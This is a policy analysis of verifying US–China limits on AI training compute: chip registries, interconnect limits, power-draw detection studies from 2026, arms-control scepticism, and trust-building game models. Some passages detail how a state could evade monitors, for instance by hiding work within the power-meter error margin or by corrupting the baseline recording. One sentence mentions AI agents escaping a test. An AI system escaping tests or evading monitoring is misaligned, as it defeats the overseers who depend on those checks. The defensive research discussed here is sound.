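| Security features in the AI chips | Which code and data the chips used | Break the security, or build a flaw into the chip | Some features exist but are probably not secure against a state |
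| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Tamper with the taps | Needs research and suitable devices |
| Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters | Whether the chips are doing more than the operator declared | Keep the extra work within the margin of error | Needs research; laboratory tests began in 2026 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Use a few loyal people | Could start soon |
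| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Choose people who lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Keep the secret well | In use, and may need no cooperation |

The first task in verifying limits on AI is to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of who owns each AI chip and where it is, which they think states could set up in less than a year. They would track new chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. They consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres, since satellites cannot easily tell an AI data centre from any other.

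Chips already in use are harder to find. There are millions, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* mentions reports that smuggled American chips may be helping Chinese developers. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and senators added a version to their annual defence bill. Such tracking would help Washington enforce its export controls, but a treaty registry would also have to cover chips in the United States.

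An inventory of chips only helps if inspectors know how many chips are enough to matter, and critics object that small or scattered training runs are hard to detect. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to hide a large run would spread it out, perhaps over sites with about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

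Their most practical answer is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' text questions, but they could not exchange updates quickly enough to train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras, without needing to see any code. The limit would hinder some legitimate work, such as processing video, and new training methods that need less communication might weaken it. It also would not stop training runs small enough to fit within one group. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small runs, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computer users, but acknowledge that small-scale uses of advanced models may also be dangerous.

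At declared data centres, inspectors would compare the identification numbers on a random sample of chips with the registry. If an operator had removed 1 per cent of its chips, a check of only 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and jointly guarded gates would show whether anyone moved chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart cite the continuous monitoring under the START treaty as a precedent and think states could introduce something similar within two years.

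**Power and network monitoring.** Inspectors who know where the chips are would still need to find out what the chips are doing. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors would compare with the declared work. Power meters would help them judge whether the declared work could account for all the computation. Inspectors would also re-run random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched.

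**Attestation.** Chips could also produce tamper-evident records of their own use. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. Baker and colleagues think this could give inspectors the most direct view of a chip's work, but that current chips are too easy to hack. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. If chips had a flaw that software could not fix, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. American and Chinese inspectors might also distrust each other's chip makers. Attestation is therefore probably the least likely of these checks to be ready soon.

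Interviews and intelligence gathering might expose a large secret run, because it needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise to contribute to advanced AI or chip making, so governments could also check that these people had not moved to a secret project. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and ready to use, but cannot say how well they would work. That depends on how many people a state had to tell and how loyal they were.

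### How the layers cover one another

Layers make up for one another's weaknesses if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer alone had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret run. Three independent layers would together have about a 66 per cent chance, which is enough in the invented example if inspectors discover the run early. If they discover it only after training, the required chance is 86 per cent. Five layers would reach 83 per cent, so all six would be needed.

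Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but some could fail together. A security service that frightened staff into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. If analysts used the same trusted computers to process data from network taps and power meters, a flaw in those computers would affect both. A state could also hide part of a run in a declared data centre and part elsewhere, keeping each part too small to notice.

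*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how one check can strengthen another. It examines how much hidden computation an operator could run without raising the power reading above a level that honest work could explain. Some can go undetected because the energy used per operation varies. Suppose an operator declares 100 operations, and inspectors know only that each uses between 1 and 1.5 joules. They have to accept any reading up to 150 joules. If the declared work uses only 100 joules, the operator has 50 to spare, enough for 100 hidden operations at half a joule each. Uncertainty about the energy used by fans and idle chips gives it a little more room, while the time left on the machine limits how many hidden operations it can run.

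Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that power readings alone could, in the worst case, miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a simpler number format that runs faster. This is a cautious upper bound, but a schedule they designed to match the expected energy use still hid work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity.

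Inspectors can narrow the uncertainty by re-running the declared work. If they found that each operation in the invented example cost between 1 and 1.05 joules, the operator could hide only 10 operations instead of 100. In the most restricted case, when inspectors could re-run the work under the observed operating conditions, Kimpson and colleagues reduced their bound from 1.16 to 0.059. Inspectors need both checks, because the calculation assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm.

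Even an error of 0.059 may be too much in a very large data centre. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, it would equal the full-time work of about 5,900 chips. Baker and colleagues count several months' work by thousands of chips as large-scale, so a run that their agreement should cover could fit within the error. Inspectors would need evidence from another layer, or governments would have to set a higher threshold.

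### What tests in 2026 found

Inspectors may not need to count every operation if they can recognise training by its power draw, which follows a different pattern from that of inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, summarises two earlier studies from 2026 that trained software to tell the two apart. Both reached at least 97 per cent accuracy under ordinary conditions. When operators disguised a light form of training in ways the software had not encountered, detection fell to 43 per cent in one study and to between 48 and 88 per cent in the other. A second test in the latter study, which looked for each update to the model, raised detection to at least 98 per cent.

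Kimpson tried a different method, which Scher and Thiergart had suggested. He recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 chip drew during 23.4 hours of permitted work, then used software to flag anything that looked different, so the software needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a further test, he mixed short bursts of training into permitted work, and the software detected all 188 of the bursts he scored, usually about three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

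The result is strong, but Kimpson used only one chip and a small model, and he did not test an operator that adjusted its disguise to defeat his software. At the same error rate, sensors on 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving strangely at once. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, first asking for clarification and then, if necessary, opening a focused investigation or temporarily shutting down the chips.

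At a larger scale, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden among declared inference when the chips train in step. Over a long run, the method caught most hidden training within a day. If the run lasts months, that leaves rivals time to respond, so this case is much closer to the 0.6 in the invented example than to the 0.86. Training that did not keep the chips in step might be harder to detect.

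Work on the other technical layers is less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for customers to check whether a cloud company ran the AI model they paid for. The company records intermediate results, and the customer recalculates a selection of them inside secure hardware. Inspectors could use the same principle to re-run declared work, but a state would have far more resources to cheat with than a cloud company.

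*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates several proposals as still needing research. One would have chips regularly save snapshots of a model during training so that inspectors could check the record later. Another, which nobody had prototyped, would prevent a large run from starting until several parties had approved it cryptographically.

### Inspectors in place of missing technology

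Scher and Thiergart argue that states need not wait for all this technology, because people with enough access can do much of the same work. If chips cannot securely report their own location, inspectors can visit and count them. If nobody trusts a chip's record of what it computed, inspectors can look at the code while it runs. Each substitution shows inspectors more of the other side's secrets, which is a large part of what makes it politically difficult.

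Kimpson's experiment shows why some of this human access might remain necessary even after the sensors work. His method relies on an honest recording of permitted work, but the operator controls the chip while inspectors make the recording. When he left a permitted activity out of the recording, the software raised alarms almost constantly whenever the chip did that activity, so inspectors would know something was wrong. Deliberate corruption was much harder to notice. When he added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the software completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms.

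Inspectors could not rely on running some training openly to see whether the software flagged it, because the corrupted system still flagged more than 99 per cent of open training while missing the hidden kind. Scher and Thiergart proposed a safer approach, in which an inspector reviews the code while making the recording and can then leave routine monitoring to the sensors. The operator would have to reveal its code only briefly instead of continuously.

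A first agreement could therefore combine a chip registry, visits, cameras, interviews and limits on connections, and add power meters as tests improve. This would be cruder than the full six-layer system, and its weakest point would probably be chips that states acquired before the registry began. Even so, a state planning a secret run would have to hide the chips from the registry, the building from foreign intelligence and the project from its own staff.

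Better verification tools will depend on funding. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device, sealed in a box beside each AI chip, in less than two years, but warned that work had to begin early. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, urge Washington to speed up verification research so that governments that distrust each other have the option of an agreement. American and Chinese researchers are also working together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues compare approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of governments and companies.

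Scher and Thiergart's estimates of what is feasible also assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to admit foreign inspectors. They compare this political will to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but on a global scale.

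## The case that neither route produces restraint

Scher and Thiergart's timetable for chip registries and inspections depends on political will that neither Washington nor Beijing has shown. Sceptics of arms control doubt that states can find it while they remain rivals, however good the technology becomes. They argue that hostile governments sign only the limits that matter least, that hotlines and inspection schemes can both do damage, and that the country leading in AI is safer keeping its lead than bargaining over it. Krass gave them some support in SIPRI's chapter on the politics of verification, where he observed that engineers never have to solve the same technical problem twice, but détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight.

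### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray (1992) argued in *House of Cards* that the more reason two nations have to fight, the less interest they have in arms control, so it succeeds only when they don't need it. Gray called this the arms control paradox and concluded that arms control had never worked because it could not work.

Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, revives the argument for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. Her premise is that governments buy weapons to serve political aims. A government that wants to change the international order will not give up the weapons it needs to do so, so it signs only limits that leave them alone or that bind its rival more tightly. If a limit later gets in the way, the government cheats. A democracy keeps to the treaty and is slow to punish the cheating, because leaders who presented the agreement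 as a success don't want to tell voters that it failed.

Her Cold War evidence is that Soviet strategic nuclear weapons increased about fourfold between 1972 and 1985, the years of the SALT agreements. She quotes US defense secretary Harold Brown, who said of the Soviets in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". She also rejects the hope that negotiating improves relations, citing Churchill's 1932 complaint that disarmament talks had made governments more suspicious by drawing their attention to one another's armaments. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) traces that hope to an American belief that patience and reason can settle any disagreement.

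Dodge's argument has a gap. If treaties hold back the United States, they can restrain a government that keeps them, and her complaint is that the other side breaks them. Inspectors are there to expose such cheating, although exposure achieves little if nobody responds. Dodge proposes that when an administration brings Congress an agreement, Congress demand a list of the most likely violations and the consequences for each. An advocate of inspection could accept that proposal without changing the rest of their position.

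The paradox also leaves out interests that enemies share. Two governments can want opposite things and still both lose from an accidental war, or from spending that gives neither an advantage. In *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, a study of the European experience, Fisher (1998) points out that rivals can cooperate in limited ways without removing the causes of their conflict, as long as their reasons to cooperate become strong enough for small steps. A hotline is such a step, and Gray's reasoning hardly applies to it because it requires neither side to give up a weapon.

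Some defenders of arms control go further and argue that restraint can itself help to create better relations. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* makes this argument in answer to Gray's paradox. It is harder to support because, as Fisher notes, nobody has established whether CBMs caused the improvement in East–West relations, helped along a change that had already begun, or made no difference.

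Amy Nelson uses the phrase "arms control paradox" for the way rapid technological change makes agreements both more urgent and harder to reach. Her version may describe AI better than Gray's, because uncertainty about a changing technology can obstruct agreements even between governments on fairly good terms.

### Testing the paradox on three agreements

An agreement counts against Gray's paradox if hostile governments reached it and it stopped at least one of them from doing something it would otherwise have done. The evidence of hostility has to come from something other than the agreement itself. Otherwise no agreement could count against the paradox, because any treaty could be taken as proof that relations were already good enough to allow it, and a modest one could also be dismissed as unimportant.

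The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fits the paradox best. It limited battleships and fortified bases in the Pacific, and the United States and Britain used it to hold Japan to six-tenths of their own naval strength, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts. The limits worked while Japan was willing to accept third place. Japan cheated on the limits and then abandoned them in the 1930s, when war was becoming more likely and they would have been most useful.

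The 1963 test ban fits Gray's argument badly. American and Soviet leaders signed it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, so hostility had not made agreement impossible. Gray could reply that the ban was unimportant, since both sides kept developing weapons through underground tests. But both had tested bombs in the open air in 1962, and neither did so again. They gave up something they had been doing, although they could test underground instead and watch each other for violations without inspectors.

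The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is mixed evidence. Nixon signed it in Moscow less than three weeks after he ordered the mining of North Vietnamese harbours that Soviet ships were using. It restricted defences against nuclear missiles, and those restrictions lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. *The Purposes of Arms Control* attributes its appeal partly to the different motives it could serve. Some supporters wanted fewer weapons, some a more stable balance, and others an American advantage. Rivals may likewise sign the same text for opposed reasons, so they don't need friendship or a common aim.

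Dodge is right that Soviet warheads multiplied after 1972. But that year's SALT agreement capped missile launchers, and each side could still put more warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union expanded where the agreement allowed it to, which shows how narrow the limits were as much as it shows Soviet bad faith.

Gray's paradox therefore predicts what rivals will refuse to give up better than it predicts whether they will sign anything. It is still a serious problem for limits on AI, because both governments regard advanced AI as very valuable and a cap on it would require a much larger sacrifice than the test ban did. A duty to declare large training runs would require less, because both countries could go on building.

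### When a hotline replaces a harder decision

The objection to CBMs is that they can make things worse. Desjardins (1996), in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, argued that advocates had oversold CBMs after the Cold War. In her view, they take as much negotiation as other security agreements and can fail in the same ways, but yield "far fewer substantial results". She also criticised regional security specialists for relabelling all kinds of contact between states as confidence-building. According to Fisher, she thought the emphasis had moved from military security to cooperation, and that states might develop the confidence-building process at the expense of their security.

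Cold War Europe gives her some support. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) finds that NATO and the Soviet Union kept quarrelling over military exercises despite the rules about them, and finds little sign that the rules gave either side confidence in the other's good intentions. That counts against the larger claims for CBMs, but it does not show that notice of exercises failed in its more modest purpose of preventing false alarms.

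Desjardins's worry about process suggests that a channel could do harm, because leaders who can point to a hotline face less pressure to do something more demanding. This would be a strong objection to the incident channel between Washington and Beijing if the two governments had been close to a limit on AI and had settled for the channel instead. But McGuire judges that the modest September result may be near the most the relationship allows, which suggests that they were not close to a limit.

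The objection is stronger when applied to each country's domestic politics. A president can announce a hotline without the reporting rules that Triolo thinks must come first, and legislators or AI companies may oppose those rules. Without them, Washington would pass on only what companies chose to tell it. If Beijing took silence to mean that nothing had gone wrong, it would be worse informed than if it had no hotline and expected no call. Advocates of a hotline can answer this by pressing for the reporting rules at the same time, as Triolo does.

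### When no amount of inspection is enough

Opponents of an agreement can also defeat it by demanding better verification. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a study of the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, Nancy Gallagher found that the assumptions about verification that dominated American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. In *Verification and advanced co-operative security* (2002), she adds that a state may demand exacting inspection either to be sure of compliance or to make the talks fail. Outside observers may not be able to tell which motive is behind the demand.

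Daley gives an example from the test-ban debate. A bomb that explodes inside a large enough underground cavity shakes the ground less, so a state might disguise a test this way. The effect was real, but nobody knew how easily a state could dig such a cavity, contain the explosion and hide the other signs. Opponents of a ban assumed that a cheating state would succeed at all three, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. *Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1993), an article in the journal *Science & Global Security*, is more critical of the opponents and accuses them of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring. It attributes the delay mainly to several American administrations' unwillingness to face the question of a ban.

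One government may even apply opposite standards to two agreements. Gallagher writes that George W. Bush's administration said it could reach a strategic arms agreement quickly without detailed verification, and that such verification would only "institutionalise mistrust". The same administration withdrew support for a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because the proposed measures could miss secret work with small amounts of pathogens. There was a technical reason to treat the cases differently, since a small amount of a pathogen can matter more than a few extra warheads. But the administration's attitude to each agreement also affected how much uncertainty it would accept.

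Both sides of such a dispute could already cite the 2026 experiments on power monitoring accurately. Opponents of a compute threshold could cite the study whose software missed most of the training disguised in unfamiliar ways, while supporters could cite the one in which a second test caught nearly all of it. They could then argue over how large a secret run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. No experiment can settle those questions, because the answers depend on how much risk a government will take.

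Ford, who worked on arms control in the first Trump administration, agrees that officials have to decide how much certainty is enough and whether to worry more about false alarms or missed violations. In *Arms Control Challenges in Strategic Technology Competition* (2025), he still insists that analysts must not let politics decide the facts. Daley proposes settling more of the facts early. American and Chinese experts would agree on the kinds of cheating to test for, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked on methods for monitoring a nuclear test ban before governments agreed on one. Its work took two decades, which he thinks is far too long for AI.

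Joint tests would make it harder to invent objections, but they could not make a reluctant government accept the remaining risk. Gallagher's history is therefore a good reason not to expect better sensors alone to produce an agreement. It is a weaker argument against verification itself, since some of opponents' doubts are genuine and a sound system has to address them.

### The argument for staying ahead

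Sceptics who think the AI competition will decide who leads the world have little reason to improve either route. Ford says Chinese leaders believe that Britain dominated the 19th century and the United States the 20th because each led the industrial revolution of its time, and intend China to lead the next one, which AI will help to drive. He also cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the only country with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Ford declines to predict whether superintelligence will arrive, but accepts that the comparison may be a compelling argument for a race.

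On that view, a leader that accepts a limit risks its position in exchange for a promise. Trump's vow in 2026 to oppose international regulation that would "control or stifle" AI fits this reasoning. Dodge, writing mainly about nuclear weapons, concludes that the United States is "likely to be more secure without arms control treaties" of the kind it has usually signed.

The same belief gives Beijing a reason to see American offers of limits as a trap. A cap agreed while the United States leads could keep China in second place, much as the 1922 ratio kept Japan's navy smaller than the American and British fleets. This suspicion is consistent with China's objections to measures that might stop it from catching up, and Beijing can point to Washington's chip limits as an example. However, Ford's account is an American reading of Chinese motives, and suspicion did not stop China from agreeing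 to the incident channel.

A country can try to stay ahead and still have a hotline, and Chan even thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made the talks easier to approve. But a lead does not protect a country from its own accidents, such as AI agents escaping a test, and racing to keep the lead may make these more likely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that competition pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety. He also warns that a state that believes its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Trying to stay ahead could therefore be most dangerous when a country is close to succeeding.

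### What would show the sceptics right about AI

The argument for staying ahead depends on how long a lead lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country is six months ahead. AI lets its researchers work 10 per cent faster than the rival's, which adds 1.2 months to the lead each year. The rival recovers three months a year by copying published work, hiring experts and stealing secrets. The lead therefore shrinks by 1.8 months a year and disappears in a little over three years. If AI made the leader's researchers 50 per cent faster instead, it would add six months a year, and the lead would grow by three months a year.

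Sceptics would therefore have strong evidence if the gap between the best American and Chinese models widened over several generations while China was still copying what it could. The leader would then have little reason to accept monitoring, as Daley acknowledges, and the follower might have little left to offer in return. Baker and colleagues expect advanced capabilities to spread, which would make a permanent lead less likely. They could be wrong if AI systems took over most of the work of improving AI.

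In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a lasting lead in AI would not be enough to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, because even very advanced AI would not let a country reliably destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or stop every missile. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect their controls from outside networks. If he is right, the leader could become much richer and stronger without being able to invade safely, and both countries would still want to avoid an accidental war. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if AI could reliably find missile submarines or make missile defences nearly perfect.

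Governments may act before anyone knows whether Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI affect stability as much as its actual capabilities do. A government convinced that it could gain a permanent lead would behave as the sceptics predict even if it was mistaken, and Gray's paradox would hold as long as it kept that belief.

The sceptics' other two charges need different evidence. Desjardins's criticism would apply to the incident channel if one government knew of a serious AI incident that threatened the other and did not warn it. Gallagher's would apply to a compute threshold if a government rejected a monitoring system that had passed tests the government itself had set in advance. The channel dates only from September 2026, and neither government has publicly said what a monitoring system would have to detect.

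## Whether inspection creates trust or needs it

On-site checks of a compute threshold would require Washington and Beijing to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Neither trusts the other, so it matters whether inspection requires trust first. Ronald Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" when he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1987. It is unclear from the proverb why a government would verify a rival it trusts, or agree to inspectors from one it doesn't.

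### Three answers

During the Cold War, American governments mostly treated inspection as a replacement for trust. They assumed that Soviet leaders meant to cheat or might later decide to, so they demanded highly intrusive inspection. As US secretary of state, John Kerry similarly defended the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as "based exclusively on verification and proof". *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations* (Alecsandru, 2020), a doctoral thesis on three American treaties with Moscow, calls this the "inverse" view because it holds that the need for inspection rises as trust falls.

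Alecsandru herself thinks that trust has to come before inspection, and so do Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, a chapter on the INF Treaty. They reason that a leader who admits inspectors risks exposing the country's secrets and, if the other side gives nothing in return, looking weak at home. The leader therefore has to judge whether the rival's leaders mean well and can deliver what they promise. Alecsandru applies this to what the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that shows compliance can also reveal weaknesses and secrets. She thinks the access negotiators accept depends partly on how far they trust their counterparts. Soviet officials made a similar argument. Roland Timerbaev, a senior diplomat, wrote in 1983 that arms agreements must rest on "a certain degree of mutual trust".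 The argument may be right, even though it suited a government that did not want inspectors.

Wheeler and colleagues treat a willingness to accept vulnerability as the main sign of trust. If admitting inspectors counts as accepting vulnerability, then every state that admits them trusts its rival by definition. Wheeler and colleagues also cite Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka, who hold nearly the opposite view, that people who trust each other hardly feel vulnerable. A fair test of the trust-first view has to look for evidence of trust from before the decision to admit inspectors.

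A third answer is that inspection produces trust through a record of kept promises. Krass, in his SIPRI study, counted building confidence among the purposes of verification. Each visit that finds what the host declared is a reason to expect the same next time. These visits directly build confidence that the host is keeping one rule, but that confidence becomes trust only if the other government takes compliance as evidence about the host's intentions.

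Krass also saw that this could fail when a government is sure its rival will cheat. Such a government can read a clean inspection as proof that the rival hides things well, and will then demand more inspection and distrust the results even more. Wheeler and colleagues report that officials in Reagan's first administration reasoned this way about Soviet compliance.

Inspectors may still help by giving both governments the same facts. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) distinguish public misperceptions, which lead to eventual cooperation, from private ones, which lead to conflict traps. An intelligence agency's suspicion is private, and the suspected government may not know about it. If an inspector raises the same suspicion, that government can answer it.

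### How much trust restraint requires

A simple game shows how far inspection can replace trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 10 if both sides hold back and 5 if it races while its rival holds back. It gets 0 if both race, and it loses 20 if it holds back while its rival races. The state would rather cooperate than exploit its rival, but it fears being exploited. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

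Let *p* be the probability the state gives to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), and racing is worth 5*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.8, so the state should hold back only if it thinks there is at least an 80 per cent chance that its rival will too.

If inspectors discover early that a rival is racing, the state can catch up before it has fallen far behind, so inspection reduces its loss.

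| Arrangement | Result of holding back while the rival races | Belief needed before holding back pays |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | −20 | 0.80 |
| Inspectors give early warning | −5 | 0.50 |
| Inspectors give early warning, but the rival's inspectors also learn secrets | −10 | 0.67 |
| Inspectors remove the whole loss | 0 | Any belief above zero |

With these payoffs, a state that would lose *L* if exploited needs a belief of at least *L*/(*L* + 5) that its rival will comply. Inspection can therefore partly substitute for trust, as the inverse view holds, since early warning lowers the required belief from 0.8 to 0.5. But the state still needs some trust unless inspection removes the whole loss, as the trust-first view holds. Inspection can also raise the required belief. If the rival's inspectors learned so much that the state would lose 30 instead of 20 if exploited, the required belief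 would rise to about 0.86. A government with a great deal to hide might therefore reasonably refuse inspectors even if it intended to comply.

The game leaves out deterrence, which can further reduce the need for trust. A rival that would like to cheat may decide not to if it expects to be caught, as the earlier arithmetic on detection showed. Suppose inspection would stop half of all untrustworthy rivals from cheating. A state that needs a 67 per cent chance of restraint could then hold back even if it thought its rival had only a one in three chance of being trustworthy. Half of the remaining two in three chance would also end in restraint, which brings the total to 67 per cent.

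### Kydd's model of reassurance

The game takes the state's belief as given. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd asked how rivals could raise it. In his model, each side is either trustworthy or hostile, and it knows its own type but not its rival's. A trustworthy state has the preferences described above. A hostile state prefers exploiting its rival to cooperating, so it might value exploitation at 10 and mutual restraint at 5. The two sides meet first over a smaller issue and then over the main one, and each can use the first meeting to learn about the other.

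Suppose each side thinks the other is equally likely to be trustworthy or hostile. That 0.5 chance of trustworthiness is below the 0.8 needed for restraint on the main issue. The table shows what each type can expect over both meetings if its rival would treat a first step as proof of good intentions and a refusal as proof of hostility.

| Stakes of the first step, compared with the main issue | Trustworthy state takes the step | Trustworthy state refuses | Hostile state takes the step | Hostile state refuses |
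|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 0.5 |
| 50 per cent | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 100 per cent | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 5 |

At 10 per cent, a hostile state would also take the step, because a small sacrifice now lets it exploit a trusting rival later, so taking the step is no evidence of trustworthiness. At 100 per cent, neither type will risk it. At 50 per cent, a trustworthy state expects to lose 2.5 on the first step, since its rival may be hostile, but to gain 5 on the main issue. A hostile state would have to give up more, because it also forgoes the gain from exploiting its rival immediately. Only the trustworthy state takes the step, so its rival can safely trust it.

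With these payoffs, the first step works if its stakes are between 40 and 67 per cent of the main issue. If each side saw only a 0.2 chance that the other was trustworthy, the range would shrink to between about 12 and 13 per cent. Kydd concludes that a suitable step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at first, because a trustworthy state is always more willing than a hostile one to risk cooperation. But when trust is this low, the range is so narrow that the two sides may have trouble finding such a step.

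Agreeing to inspection can be a step of this kind. A state that plans to cheat has more to fear from inspectors than one that plans to comply, so a rival can learn something from a state's consent before any inspector arrives. Agreeing to a hotline is probably too easy to serve this purpose, since a hostile government would want one as well. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing can be useful in an accident even if it reveals little about what either government intends.

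### A laboratory test

Kydd's result assumes that players calculate well. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested whether people behave as he predicted. They recruited 321 participants at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each round, a computer paired participants at random and made each trustworthy or hostile. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three.

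Each pair then played two games for money. In the second, a trustworthy player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner, 33 cents if neither cooperated and nothing if exploited. For hostile players, the first two amounts were swapped. With these payoffs, a trustworthy player could expect to earn at least as much by cooperating if they thought the partner was at least 50% likely to cooperate. The first game had the same structure, but its payoffs ranged from one fifth to twice the size of those in the second. Between the games, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if correct, and stated how sure they were.

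Players responded to the stakes in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first game was worth a fifth of the second, trustworthy players made up less than 60 per cent of those who cooperated in it, so cooperating revealed little about whether a player was trustworthy. When it was worth twice as much, they made up nearly 85 per cent, but few people took the risk of cooperating. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the value of the first game was in between.

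But trustworthy pairs cooperated much less often than the theory predicted. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions to favour cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, the model implied that every trustworthy pair would cooperate in the second game. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40 per cent. Even when players knew that two in three participants were trustworthy, the rate peaked at 54 per cent. When only one in three were trustworthy and the stakes were middling, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

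Excessive suspicion seems to explain part of the shortfall. Trustworthy players refused to cooperate in the first game 43 per cent of the time in conditions where cooperation was the better bet. Those who refused raised their trust less after seeing a partner cooperate. They also guessed the partner's type correctly only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who had cooperated. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first game earned them an average of 91 cents, compared with 65 for refusing.

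The experiment gives the trust-first view limited support. Starting trust mattered more than Kydd had claimed, and a sound first step often failed to persuade people who began as pessimists. But the players were students who could not talk to each other and changed partners after two games. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced officials might behave more rationally. The experiment also had no inspectors, so it tests whether a costly step builds trust, not whether a long record of inspection does.

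### The Stockholm Document of 1986

The Stockholm Document is a useful historical test because it added inspection to a set of confidence-building measures. The 35 states of the Helsinki process lowered the threshold for giving notice of military exercises from 25,000 troops to 13,000. They also allowed any member to send inspectors if it doubted another's compliance, and each state had to accept up to three inspections a year. The Soviet Union agreed for the first time to let foreign inspectors onto its territory to look at its forces.

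According to Wheeler and colleagues, the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB all opposed the concession. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, accused the Soviet negotiator Oleg Grinevsky of "state treason" in meetings of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Gorbachev overruled them. Wheeler and colleagues see his decision as a first step of trust, made easier by his meeting with Reagan in Geneva in November 1985, where they pledged not to seek military superiority.

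The timing does not fit that account well. In January 1986 Gorbachev had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and Washington had rejected the idea. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recalled a feeling that the hand Gorbachev extended had been "left suspended in mid-air". The Chernobyl nuclear accident in April then persuaded Gorbachev that someone had to break the cycle of secrecy and suspicion. So he accepted inspectors after Reagan had disappointed him and before the two met for a second time, at Reykjavik in October. Wheeler and colleagues themselves call it an open question whether he would have done so without the Geneva meeting.

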